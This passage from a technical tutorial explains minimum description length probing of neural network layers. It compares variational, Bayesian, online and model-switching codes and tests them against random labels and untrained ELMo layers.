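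For the final figure, the researcher averages the loss on all the labels over several sets of weights drawn from β. Using only the means of the weights does not give the codelength. Alice also sends the width of the prior at the start. Blier and Ollivier chose a standard deviation of 0.05 because it gave the shortest codes.

This code needs no held-out labels, because a probe that memorises its training labels needs precise weights, which take many bits to encode. Blier and Ollivier trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST with this code. The weights accounted for about half of the codelength when the labels were true. When the labels were random, the codelength settled at that of the uniform code and the weights held almost no information.

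### A version that prunes the probe

Voita and Titov used a form of the variational code that Louizos, Ullrich and Welling developed in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (2017) to shrink networks. Each unit that feeds into a layer has a scale z, and every weight leaving that unit has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation z. The scale has its own prior, which favours values near zero but still permits large ones. Training learns a distribution for each scale and each weight.

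If a unit is not very useful, the learned distribution of its scale becomes wide compared with its mean, and the unit contributes mostly noise. The program then removes the unit and all its outgoing weights, so training produces a smaller probe as well as a codelength. Voita and Titov's part-of-speech probes started with 1,000 units in each hidden layer and ended with between 33 and 75. The first layer's inputs are the features themselves, so the method also shows how many features the probe uses.

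Louizos and colleagues offer two priors for the scales. The log-uniform prior has a density proportional to 1/|z|. The area under this curve is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution, and no real code corresponds to it. Their formula assigns zero bits to a removed unit, which amounts to choosing a zero point for the code length. Differences between layers are still meaningful if the layers have the same width and the same starting probe, but the compression ratio depends on the zero point. The other prior, the half-Cauchy, is a proper distribution and avoids this problem.

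### The Bayesian code

Alice can also avoid choosing weights altogether. She and Bob average the predictions of every possible probe, weighted by the prior, and use the average to encode all the labels at once:

L = −log₂ ∫ p(y₁ … yₙ | x₁ … xₙ, θ) α(θ) dθ

The integral is the Bayesian marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the probability of the labels before anyone knows the weights. For the eight equivalent rules above, it is 8/2,048 times the probability that one such rule assigns to the labels, plus a negligible amount from the other rules. The codelength is therefore 8 bits plus the bits needed to encode the labels with one of the eight rules, the same as with bits-back.

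For neural probes nobody can compute the integral exactly, but the variational codelength is always at least as long as the Bayesian one. As Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*, write it, the difference is

L(variational) − L(Bayesian) = KL(β‖posterior)

The posterior is the prior reweighted by how well each set of weights predicts the labels. The two lengths are equal only if β equals the posterior. Blier and Ollivier print the arguments of this divergence in the opposite order, which gives a different quantity.

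The Bayesian code is also an online code. Bob predicts each label by averaging over all probes, weighted by how well they fitted the earlier labels. By the chain rule of probability, the losses on these predictions add up to the code's length. Bob needs no stopping rule, and the total does not depend on the order of the labels.

Li and colleagues describe another option, normalised maximum likelihood. It divides the maximum probability that any probe in the family can assign to the actual labels by the sum of these maxima over all possible label sequences. With 45 classes and only 10 labels, there are already more than 10¹⁶ sequences, so the sum is infeasible to compute for neural probes.

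### Scoring representations by their evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, scored each representation by the marginal likelihood. They fitted probes with zero, one or two hidden layers, tuned the weight penalty to maximise the marginal likelihood, and kept the best result for each representation. They approximated the marginal likelihood from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, rather than using a variational bound, so the estimate can be above or below the true value. Dividing their log score, in nats, by −ln 2 gives a codelength in bits.

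In a comparison of representations on 28 language tasks, random vectors never scored best, and the best probe for them was always linear, since there was nothing to learn beyond the most common class. For trained representations of words, the best probe usually had a hidden layer. On two of the four sentence tasks, a linear probe was always best, but its scores were barely better than those for random vectors. The simplest explanation is that the probes had learned little more than the class frequencies.

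fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, scored higher than the more advanced BERT at predicting tense. BERT scored higher on grammatical case in every language except Turkish, where fastText did better on all the word-level tasks. Turkish builds words from chains of suffixes, and fastText builds its vectors from pieces of words.

Immer and colleagues also found that linear probes can overfit. When they weakened the weight penalty on German part-of-speech probes, the gap between training and test loss grew and the marginal likelihood fell. In another experiment, they gave every weight its own penalty, which effectively set many weights to zero. The resulting marginal likelihood is no longer a complete codelength, because it leaves out the bits needed to send the penalties. A single penalty takes only a few bits, but a separate one for each weight amounts to a second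 set of parameters fitted to the labels.

Any score of this kind has a more general limit. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that it gives the amount of inductive bias as a single number but no way to test competing explanations of where that bias comes from.

**A fast version for linear probes.** The integral has an exact solution if the probe is a linear regression with Gaussian noise. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, use this to rank pretrained models. Let F be the matrix of features, with n rows and D columns, y the targets, a the inverse variance of the prior and b the inverse variance of the noise. Then

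ln p(y|F) = (n/2) ln b + (D/2) ln a − (n/2) ln 2π − (b/2)‖Fm − y‖² − (a/2)‖m‖² − ½ ln|A|

with A = aI + bFᵀF and m = bA⁻¹Fᵀy, the average weights after seeing the data. The term with ‖Fm − y‖² measures the misfit. The terms with ‖m‖² and |A| grow when the probe needs large or precise weights. The algorithm alternates between computing m and updating a and b, and it usually converges within three rounds. LogME is the result divided by n.

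For one image model and dataset, computing LogME took 50 seconds, including 37 to extract the features. Fine-tuning the model with a search over settings took 161,000 seconds. Across nine image datasets, the weighted rank correlation between ten models' LogME scores and their fine-tuned accuracy was about 0.5 or more, and 0.7 or 0.8 for most datasets. These tests compared whole models after fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence that LogME ranks the frozen layers of one model correctly.

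LogME treats each class as a separate regression with targets 0 and 1 and averages over the classes, so its score is the logarithm of a density, not a codelength for the class labels. Four models scored between 0.934 and 0.950 on a dataset of aircraft photographs, which would be impossible if the score were the log probability of a label, because that is never above zero. LogME can narrow 24 layers down to a few, but it doesn't give a compression ratio.

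### The codes compared on images

Blier and Ollivier used several codes to compute codelengths for the labels of two image datasets. The entries marked ">" include only the weights, so the full codes would be longer.

| Code | MNIST (kilobits) | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | > 8,600 | 98.4% | > 428,000 | 92.9% |
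| Two-part, compressed network | > 400 | 98.4% | > 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Online | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The variational code was shorter than the uniform one on both datasets, but it was more than five times as long as the online code on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10. The same paper also reports slightly worse variational results, with 24.1 kilobits and 95.5% accuracy on MNIST and 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the gap between the codes is large with either set of numbers.

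Blier and Ollivier report results from the best network for each code. The variational code did best with small networks. The online results come from much deeper ones, and on CIFAR-10 the training also used altered copies of the images. The table therefore doesn't show how much longer the variational code is for a given network.

Blier and Ollivier suggest several reasons for the gap. Training may not have found the best β. Even the best β may be far from the posterior, because they used a separate Gaussian for each weight, which leaves out correlations between weights. The exact Bayesian code might also be longer than the online one, in which case no choice of β would close the gap. They doubt that the prior caused the gap, since Gaussian priors of various widths and one other type of prior gave similar results.

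Later work supports the explanation that β was a poor match for the posterior. Many settings of the weights give the same network, such as those that differ only by swapping two hidden units along with their weights. The posterior therefore has many equivalent peaks, and a single Gaussian can cover only one. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, show that this mismatch lengthens the code. The extra length disappears if β stays at the prior, so training tends to leave weights at the prior and the network underfits. In a linear model with redundant weights, the best β moves back to the prior as the number of weights grows.

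However, swapped units alone cannot explain the results on images. Covering only one of N equivalent peaks adds at most log₂ N bits. For the small convolutional network that Blier and Ollivier describe, with layers of 6, 16, 120 and 84 units, this is about 1.1 kilobits, while the gap on MNIST is 18 kilobits. Continuous changes to the weights that leave the predictions the same have no such fixed limit. Even a linear probe allows such a change, because adding the same vector to the weights of every class doesn't affect the probabilities.

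A better β shortens the code. In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) constructed a β that treats networks as equivalent if they differ only by swapped units. They proved that it fits the posterior strictly better, and in their experiments it shortened the code and improved the predictions.

For probes on frozen features, the gap can be much smaller. Voita and Titov found that the two codes agreed closely on ELMo, and they suspect that the particular variational method Blier and Ollivier used caused the larger gap. They did not test this explanation on images. Their setting also differed in other ways, since they trained small probes on features that already made the labels easy to predict.

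### Which code to use

The online code is the better default because it works with an ordinary probe and loss, and has no gap caused by a poorly fitting β. The variational code is preferable if the researcher wants the model part itself, which it gives directly, or wants to see how small a probe can be. It also doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Tran and colleagues chose it for its explicit model part and its independence from order, in a method that infers which of two variables causes the other by comparing codelengths in both directions.

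The variational code can also be shorter on small datasets, because it uses all the labels at once, while the online code trains its first probes on very few examples. On Voita and Titov's smallest dataset, with 6,851 labels, the variational code was shorter for every layer of ELMo. For the lowest layer, it took 11.5 kilobits, compared with 15.9 for the online code.

The main risk with the variational code is that its gap to the Bayesian codelength may differ between layers. If one layer takes 90 kilobits and another 95, the difference may come from the features or from a β that fits one posterior better than the other. Training from several seeds reveals only the part of this mismatch that varies between runs. When two layers are this close, the online codelength is worth computing as well. If the two codes rank the layers differently, a narrower probe is a useful further test, because wide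 hidden layers make it harder for β to match the posterior.

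## How to choose the probe

A layer's codelength changes with the probe, even if the features and labels stay the same. With the online code, it depends on which rules the probe can represent and on how quickly the training algorithm finds a good one.

Training settings can affect codelength as much as the choice of network. Bornschein and colleagues computed codelengths for whole networks on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes. With randomly drawn settings, the best result was 2.21 million nats for ResNet-50 and 1.97 million for the deeper ResNet-101. Hand-tuned settings and almost five times as much compute brought ResNet-50 down to 1.93 million nats, below the ResNet-101 result. Small probes on frozen features have fewer settings to get wrong, and Voita and Titov found codelength more stable than accuracy across ten probe settings on ELMo. Even so, a codelength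 is hard to interpret without knowing the architecture and training settings that produced it.

### What a linear probe misses

Suppose two entries of layer 5 are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is whether their signs agree. Neither entry alone is informative about the label, and no straight line separates the two classes. A linear probe therefore does no better than chance, and its codelength for 10,000 labels is about 10,000 bits. If layer 6 contains the product of the two entries, the codelength for a linear probe there is a small fraction of that. Both layers contain the full bit of information per label, but the V-information for linear probes (the part that this family can extract) is zero in layer 5. A researcher who uses only linear probes might therefore conclude that the property first appears in layer 6. A probe with a small hidden layer can compute the product itself, which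 brings the two codelengths much closer together.

Trained networks also contain information that linear probes recover poorly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Results also depend on which vector the probe receives. Linear probes for images usually receive one vector for the whole picture. According to *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), this underrates networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, because much of their useful information is spread over the vectors for local regions.

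### The case for restricting the probe

A powerful probe may learn to solve the task itself instead of revealing what the layer has already computed. *Pareto Probing* (2020) cites a proof that, under a weak assumption, a language model's vectors contain as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. An unlimited probe with unlimited data would therefore find the property in all such vectors. Researchers who restricted the probe found wider differences between vectors that depend on a word's context and vectors that don't.

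Linear probes are also easy to train and to compare across layers. They test whether the next layer could extract the property with a single weight matrix.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) accepts nonlinear probes but proposes a condition for choosing the probe family. If a researcher rotates, stretches or shifts all the feature vectors in a reversible way, the family should still contain a probe that makes the same predictions. Linear probes meet this condition, but a rule that uses the sign of one entry does not, because a rotation may spread the relevant value across several entries. Even if the family meets this condition, the codelength can change, since training may take longer to find the equivalent probe.

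### The case for counting capacity in the code

Li and colleagues argue that codelength makes it unnecessary to restrict the probe, because it already accounts for the probe's complexity. In the example above, a probe with a hidden layer needs more labels to learn the rule from layer 5 than from layer 6, and its early mistakes add bits, so the codelength is longer for layer 5.

On this view, each layer should have the probe that suits it best, as Immer and colleagues also recommend. The simplest way to choose it is to compute the codelength with K different probes, take the shortest, and add log₂ K bits to tell Bob which probe was used. With 16 probes, that adds 4 bits.

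However, the online code measures how many labels a probe needs, not how complicated the probe is, so a large probe that learns quickly adds few bits. As the dataset grows, the early mistakes also make up a smaller share of the total codelength, so a powerful probe can make very different layers look alike. The shortest codelength over several probes is the better score for choosing a layer to use with a given amount of data. Claims about how a layer represents a property should also include the linear codelength.

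*Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) advises checking whether a comparison holds across a range of probe complexities. It also warns that representations with fewer dimensions may reach their best accuracy with simpler probes. If a network's layers differ in width, comparing them using only simple probes could therefore favour the narrow layers.

### When the best probe changes with the amount of data

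Simple probes often do best on small training sets and larger probes on large ones. Suppose a researcher trains two probes on the same layer, with 1,000 labels in four classes:

| Labels in the block | Linear probe (bits) | Probe with a hidden layer (bits) | Better probe for each block (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 90 | 150 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 150 | 160 | 150 |
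| 401–1,000 | 420 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 860 | 810 | 740 |

Alice can name the better probe at the start of each of the last three blocks, which takes 1 bit each time. The total is then 743 bits, 67 fewer than with the better single probe. Blier and Ollivier used this method on CIFAR-10 to switch between the uniform code, a small network and a large network trained in two different ways. It shortened their best code from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits. On MNIST it shortened the code by only 0.05 kilobits.

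Averaging the probes' predictions, with weights based on their total losses so far, doesn't achieve the same saving. After 400 labels, the linear probe is 70 bits ahead. The other probe then gains 0.2 bits per label, so it needs 350 more labels to catch up. Until then, the average mostly follows the linear probe, even though that probe now predicts worse. The total cannot fall below the 810 bits of the better single probe.

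van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call this delay the catch-up phenomenon. They predicted the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time, with one model that used the previous character and another that used the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about 100,000 characters and built up a lead of 40,000 bits. The average of the two began to follow the better model only after about 310,000 characters, which wasted roughly 40,000 bits.

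### Readout model switching

Li and colleagues avoid the delay with readout model switching, where "readout model" is their term for a probe. K probes learn in parallel, and Alice encodes each label with a weighted average of their predictions. The weights come from a hidden Markov model, which treats the probe in use as an unseen state that can change from one label to the next. The codelength is

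L = −log₂ Σ Πₜ P(kₜ|kₜ₋₁) p(yₜ|xₜ, kₜ)

The sum runs over every possible sequence of probes k₁ … kₙ, and p(yₜ|xₜ, kₜ) is the probability that probe kₜ assigns to label yₜ after training on the earlier labels. P(kₜ|kₜ₋₁) is the prior probability of moving from one probe to another. For the first label, every probe has a prior probability of 1/K.

Li and colleagues set the later probabilities with a rule called fixed share, which Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, trace to Herbster and Warmuth:

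- P(same probe) = 1 − αₜ(K − 1)/K
- P(any particular other probe) = αₜ/K
- αₜ = (m − 1)/t

The researcher chooses m, and a larger m makes switches more likely. Switches become rarer as t grows, since the best probe changes less often once there is plenty of data. Keeping αₜ at 0 would reduce the code to the ordinary average with its catch-up delay, while keeping it at 1 would give the probes equal weights at every label, however well each had predicted earlier labels. For the first few labels, (m − 1)/t can exceed 1, so a program has to cap it at 1.

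There are Kⁿ sequences of probes, but the program needs to store only K weights. They start at 1/K, and for each label it

1. takes a share αₜ of every probe's weight and divides the total equally among all K probes (for the first label, it skips this step);
2. averages the probes' predictions with these weights, and adds −log₂ of the average probability of the true label to the codelength;
3. multiplies each probe's weight by the probability that this probe gave the true label, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1;
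4. trains every probe on the new label and on replayed earlier ones.

For example, suppose the linear probe has a weight of 0.9, the probe with a hidden layer has a weight of 0.1, and αₜ is 0.1. After sharing, the weights are 0.86 and 0.14. If the probes assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 to the true label, the weighted average is 0.542 and encoding the label takes 0.88 bits. The weights then become 0.79 and 0.21.

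Sharing keeps every probe's weight from falling close to zero. In the example with 1,000 labels and m = 2, each probe has a weight of at least 1/800 at label 400. The better probe is therefore at most 10 bits behind at that point instead of 70, and the whole code takes about 750 bits. Unlike the code that names a probe for each block, this one doesn't need messages about switches.

Bob can repeat every step, because the weights depend only on labels he has already received. The researcher can also train the probes separately, save each one's loss on every label and compute the weights afterwards. Li and colleagues did this to compare switching rules without retraining. The same calculation works for block-wise probes, since they also give a loss for every label. On ImageNet, fixed share gave much shorter codes than the ordinary average or equal weights at every label.

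### What the regret bound guarantees

Li and colleagues compare their code with an ideal one that uses the best sequence of probes, each with the weights that fit all n labels best. If that sequence has m stretches with a single probe, they bound the expected excess, in nats, by

m ln K + (m − 1) ln(n/(m − 1)) + C ln n

The first two terms are the bits needed to encode which probes to use and when to switch between them. The last term is the extra bits needed to learn the probes' weights, where C depends on the probe family and the data. All the terms grow only with the logarithm of n, so the excess per label shrinks towards zero.

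The bound on the code length added by switching holds for any data, but as printed it matches Koolen and de Rooij's result for a constant switching rate set to its ideal value, to within m nats. With a rate that falls as 1/t, the many early chances to switch lengthen the code for staying with one probe. This roughly doubles the middle term, though the total still grows logarithmically.

The bound on learning costs assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, that the probes belong to the exponential family (a class of simple statistical models), and that their weights are regularised maximum-likelihood estimates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that probes with hidden layers, trained by gradient descent, do not meet these conditions.

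Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies to very large datasets. If the true distribution belongs to the probe family, the last term grows by half a bit per weight each time the dataset doubles, as in the general formula for codelengths. Even for a linear probe on Voita and Titov's part-of-speech data, this term would exceed 400,000 bits, four times the length of their whole code. The experiments therefore support using the method on datasets of ordinary size better than the theorem does.

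### Results on 19 image datasets

Li and colleagues tested their method on VTAB, a benchmark of 19 image datasets. They compared six encoders, which came from training a ResNet-50 and an image transformer called ViT/B16 on ImageNet with three methods each. Supervised training used the ImageNet labels, and the other two methods did not. The probes ranged from linear models to networks with seven hidden layers. The table gives each encoder's average rank over the 19 datasets, with its place in brackets.

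| Training and encoder | Codelength with switching | Accuracy, linear probe | Accuracy, best deeper probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT/B16 | 1.89 (1) | 2.26 (1) | 1.84 (1) |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 2.53 (2) | 2.37 (2) | 2.63 (2) |
| Supervised, ResNet-50 | 4.42 (6) | 3.82 (3) | 4.45 (5) |
| MAE, ViT/B16 | 3.79 (3) | 3.84 (4) | 3.24 (3) |
| Supervised, ViT/B16 | 4.16 (4) | 4.18 (5) | 4.21 (4) |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 4.21 (5) | 4.53 (6) | 4.63 (6) |

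The supervised ResNet-50 is third by linear probe and last by codelength, but Li and colleagues count a difference as significant only if the average ranks are at least 1.894 apart. The encoders in third to sixth place span 0.63 ranks by codelength and 0.71 by linear probe, so the reordering could be due to chance. DINO's lead of 1.90 ranks over third place is barely significant.

The differences are clearer on VTAB's eight structured datasets, where the task is to count objects or judge their distance, position or orientation. The supervised ViT/B16 had an average codelength rank of 5.75, compared with 2.13 for BYOL, 2.38 for MAE and 2.63 for DINO. All three gaps exceed 2.92, the threshold for eight datasets. The paper gives 4.13 for this group, apparently because the thresholds for the eight structured and four specialised datasets were swapped.

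The weights also show which probe suits each dataset. For structured datasets, the best probe mostly had two to seven hidden layers, while one hidden layer was usually enough for ordinary photographs. The linear probe ranked first in only 13 of 98 combinations of encoder and photograph dataset. The encoder's training method had little effect on which depth was best.

On PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images, a network trained from scratch overtook a linear probe on BYOL features after 150,000 examples. But pretrained features generally kept an advantage on unfamiliar kinds of images if the probe was deep enough, so using only linear probes would have understated how useful the features were.

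### Using the method on individual layers

Li and colleagues scored whole encoders, so their results don't show whether switching changes the ranking of layers within one network. Testing this would require the same set of probes, the same m and the same order of examples for every layer. Early layers of image networks also need pooling because their outputs are far too large for an ordinary probe. The first group of blocks in a ResNet-50, for example, produces about 800,000 numbers per image.

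The full set of 4,608 probes would take 110,592 training runs for a network with 24 layers. Three architectures with four learning rates each would need only 288. The range of learning rates has to suit every layer. If a layer's best rate is the highest or lowest one in the set, the range is too narrow and that layer's codelength may be too long.

A probe with seven hidden layers can also learn some of the computation that the network performs in later layers, so the gaps between layers are likely to be smaller than with linear probes. Plotting the weight given to each probe at each layer is therefore useful. If weight shifts from deeper probes to the linear one between two layers, that suggests the network has put the property into linear form there.

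**Hyperparameters.** Switching reduces the dependence on any one setting, because the code can use whichever probe does best. The codelength still depends on which probes are in the set and how they learn. Li and colleagues also chose m to shorten the code, settling on 2 for ImageNet and 11 for VTAB. Sending m to Bob takes only a few bits, but a large set of probes can add substantially to the codelength on small datasets. With 4,608 probes and m = 11, the printed bound on the codelength added by switching is 178 nats for the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-100, or 0.3% of the supervised ResNet-50's codelength. For the 3,060 labels of Caltech101, it is 150 nats, or 6%.

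Switching doesn't remove the effect of data order. Li and colleagues tested this effect on CIFAR-100 with only one encoder, and order may matter more on the several VTAB datasets with fewer than 4,000 examples. They mention an old proposal by Rissanen to use the order with the shortest code, but trying every order is infeasible. Alice could try five orders, use the one with the shortest code and identify it in 2.3 bits, but the average difference over all five is still more useful for comparing layers.

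## How to check the measure against random labels and untrained networks

A probe can score well on a layer even if the network's training contributed nothing, because the probe may have memorised the labels or used information already in the input. Researchers test for memorising by training the probe on random labels, and for the contribution of training by running the probe on the layers of an untrained network. Accuracy can be high in both tests, which was Voita and Titov's main reason for proposing codelength. Their 2020 experiments on ELMo are the original evidence that codelength does better.

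### What a sound measure should do

Shuffling all the labels in a dataset removes any relation between labels and features but leaves the class frequencies unchanged. The codelength should therefore be close to that of the class-frequency code, or longer if the early probes make confident mistakes. A clearly shorter code indicates an error, such as duplicating examples after the shuffle.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a harder test for labels on words in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In their control task, each distinct word gets one random tag, drawn with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags, and keeps it in every sentence, so "walk" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and remembering its tag, and it can only guess the tags of words it has never seen.

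Control tags can be compressed, unlike shuffled labels, because words recur and Alice could send a table with one tag per distinct word. For 40,000 distinct words at 4 bits each, the table would take 160,000 bits, while the uniform codelength for Voita and Titov's data is 5.2 million bits. A sound measure therefore gives control tags a compression ratio well above 1, but a clearly longer code than the real tags, which follow patterns that many words share. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve them. This objection is weaker for codelength, which includes the bits needed to fill in the table.

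An untrained network can have a codelength far below that of the uniform code. Its random layers still preserve much of their input, so a probe can often recover a word's identity from them. If training has made a property easier to extract, the trained layer should have a shorter code than the untrained one.

### Real and random tags on ELMo

ELMo's layer 0 computes a word's vector from its letters, so the word has the same vector in every sentence. Layers 1 and 2 add information from the surrounding words. Voita and Titov trained a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on each ELMo layer. The codelengths below are in kilobits of 1,024 bits.

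| Layer | Tags | Accuracy | Online codelength | Variational codelength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real | 93.7% | 173 | 163 |
| 0 | Random | 96.3% | 302 | 267 |
| 1 | Real | 97.5% | 96 | 85 |
| 1 | Random | 91.9% | 515 | 470 |
| 2 | Real | 97.3% | 115 | 103 |
| 2 | Random | 89.4% | 717 | 612 |

On layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones. A word's vector fully determines its random tag, but its real tag may depend on the sentence. "Walk" can be a noun or a verb, and layer 0 has no information about which it is. The random tags still have the longer code, because the probe has to learn them one word at a time, whereas it can often guess a new word's real tag from the word's ending.

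This advantage of the real tags depends on the size of the dataset. Once the probe has learned the random tag of nearly every word, each further random tag takes fewer bits to encode than a real one, because layer 0 doesn't fully determine the real tags. If the vocabulary stopped growing, the random tags would have a shorter code than the real ones in a large enough dataset.

The online control codes are 1.7 times as long as the real ones at layer 0, 5.4 times at layer 1, and 6.2 times at layer 2. Voita and Titov say the control codes are at least twice as long, which is true of layers 1 and 2 but not layer 0.

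A larger factor doesn't mean a better layer. Layer 2 has the largest factor even though its code for the real tags is longer than layer 1's. Its factor is high because the random tags take 717 kilobits there, which suggests that a word's identity is harder to recover from layer 2. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), three probing methods all had much lower control accuracy on a randomly initialised model than on a trained one, so control accuracy depends on the features as well as the probe. Selectivity, Hewitt and Liang's score, has the same weakness because it subtracts control accuracy from real accuracy.

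The random tags require a larger probe, as the pruned probes from the variational code show. The numbers below give how many of the 1,024 features each probe still uses, followed by the units left in its two hidden layers.

| Layer | Probe for real tags | Probe for random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

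At each layer, the probe for the random tags has about seven times as many weights as the probe for the real tags. Hewitt and Liang had already found, by adjusting the probe's size by hand, that real tags need only a small probe. When they shrank the single hidden layer of a probe on layer 1 from 1,000 units to 45 or fewer, accuracy on the random tags fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, while accuracy on the real tags stayed at about 97%. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, didn't help.

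### Ten probe settings and five seeds

Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units. On layer 0, eight of the probes had higher accuracy on the random tags. Only the two with 50 units per layer had higher accuracy on the real tags, as expected. Both codes were shorter for the real tags with all ten probes.

The codelengths of the real tags varied little between probes. The online code for layer 1 ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits, and the code for layer 2 was always 19 to 24 kilobits longer. The codelengths of the random tags varied much more. On layer 1, they ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits, and the smallest probes gave the longest codes. Comparing real and random labels is therefore meaningful only if the same probe is used for both.

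Accuracy on the real tags was higher for layer 1 than for layer 2 in all ten settings, so probe size didn't affect that ranking. With one of the five seeds, layer 2 was more accurate, but only by about 57 of the 56,684 test words. The two layers' codelengths were well apart throughout.

Stability is useful, but it doesn't prove that layer 1 is better. Voita and Titov point out that nobody knows the true ranking of the two layers in advance. The random tags provide a firmer test because the researcher knows which labels reflect the language and which don't.

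### ELMo with untrained upper layers

For the other check, Voita and Titov used a version of ELMo trained on different text. They kept its trained layer 0 and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices, which rotate a vector without stretching it. The comparison therefore shows only what training added above layer 0.

The labels came from a suite of tasks that Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) introduced in *What do you learn from context?* The probe sees the vectors of one or two marked phrases and has to predict a label:

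- the part of speech of a word;
- the type of a phrase (constituents), such as noun phrase;
- the grammatical link between two words (dependencies);
- the kind of thing a name refers to (entities), such as a place;
- the role of a phrase in an event (semantic roles), such as the one who acts;
- whether two phrases refer to the same thing (coreference);
- how two nouns are related (relations), such as a tool and its user.

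The table gives the online codelength in kilobits, followed by the variational one. The codelengths of the two untrained layers differ by less than 1%, so the table shows only layer 2 of these.

| Task | Layer 0 | Trained layer 1 | Trained layer 2 | Untrained layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 / 483 | 192 / 209 | 216 / 252 | 294 / 273 |
| Constituents | 1,149 / 1,181 | 570 / 603 | 680 / 719 | 1,074 / 875 |
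| Dependencies | 175 / 158 | 74 / 80 | 82 / 94 | 106 / 103 |
| Entities | 40 / 40 | 27 / 27 | 26 / 30 | 35 / 34 |
| Semantic roles | 381 / 411 | 212 / 228 | 245 / 272 | 363 / 306 |
| Coreference | 60 / 57.4 | 51 / 50.3 | 55 / 56.8 | 65 / 54.3 |
| Relations | 15.9 / 11.5 | 8.8 / 8.0 | 8.6 / 8.4 | 11.7 / 9.7 |

With the online code, encoding the labels from untrained layer 1 takes between 27% (coreference) and 90% (constituents) more bits than from trained layer 1. For parts of speech, the untrained layer still achieves 62% of the saving that trained layer 1 makes over layer 0, because even randomly mixing the vectors of neighbouring words gives the probe some of the context it needs. For semantic roles, the share is only 11% with the online code but 57% with the variational code. The two codes agree much better on trained layers than on untrained ones.

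Pruning the probe doesn't separate trained from untrained layers as clearly as it separates real from random tags. For part-of-speech tagging on layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers kept 42 and 172 units with the trained network, and 50 and 228 with the untrained one.

Accuracy also passes this check on all seven tasks. A small difference in accuracy can mean a large difference in errors. For parts of speech on layer 1, accuracy is 97.8% with the trained layer and 95.7% with the untrained one, so the untrained layer gives nearly twice as many errors, while its codelength is only about 50% longer. Across the seven tasks, replacing trained layer 1 with the untrained one raises the error rate by 25% to 95%, which is about the same range as the increase in online codelength.

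Accuracy failed to distinguish trained from untrained networks in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, where an untrained network on top of ELMo's layer 0 reached 97.1% on part-of-speech tags and trained layer 2 reached 97.0%. Voita and Titov did not compute codelengths for an untrained network on that dataset, so their case for codelength over accuracy relies more on the random tags than on the untrained network.

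### Where the results contradict the summary

Untrained layers have longer codes than trained ones in all 14 comparisons with the online code and in 13 of 14 with the variational code. The exception is layer 2 on coreference, where the variational code takes 54.3 kilobits for the untrained network and 56.8 for the trained one. Voita and Titov leave this exception out of their summary of the results.

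The variational probe's poor fit is a likely cause. On trained layer 2, the ordinary probe reached 92.2% accuracy on coreference, but the variational probe reached only 90.3%. On untrained layer 2, both reached about 90.4%. So the variational probe missed information in the trained layer that an ordinary probe could use, and its codelength there is probably too long.

According to the summary, untrained layers with context are also better than layer 0. Coreference is again an exception under the online code, with 65 kilobits for the untrained layers and 60 for layer 0. The variational code gives the opposite order.

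The claim that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on every task holds only for the variational code. The online code is shorter for layer 2 on entities and relations. On entities, the online code lengths round to 26 kilobits for layer 2 and 27 for layer 1, but the actual difference is smaller, since the compression ratios are 19.9 and 19.8. With the variational code, layer 1 is about 9% better on entities.

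With the variational code, context raises the compression ratio for parts of speech from 23.4 to 41.4 in the untrained network and to 54.0 in the trained one. The untrained gain is therefore about 59% of the trained gain, although Voita and Titov say that context helps the untrained network at most half as much.

The large differences still hold, such as the one between layer 0 and trained layer 1, where both codes agree on every task. But a lead of a few percent with one code isn't enough to rank two layers. Even a larger lead can reverse with the other code. For coreference, the online code is 15% shorter for trained layer 2 than for untrained layer 2, but the variational code is 5% longer. Voita and Titov report results for several seeds only for the part-of-speech experiment with control tags, so it isn't clear how much the codelengths on the seven tasks vary between runs. Researchers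 should report two close layers as tied unless their order is the same across seeds and codes.

### Repeated words in the test data

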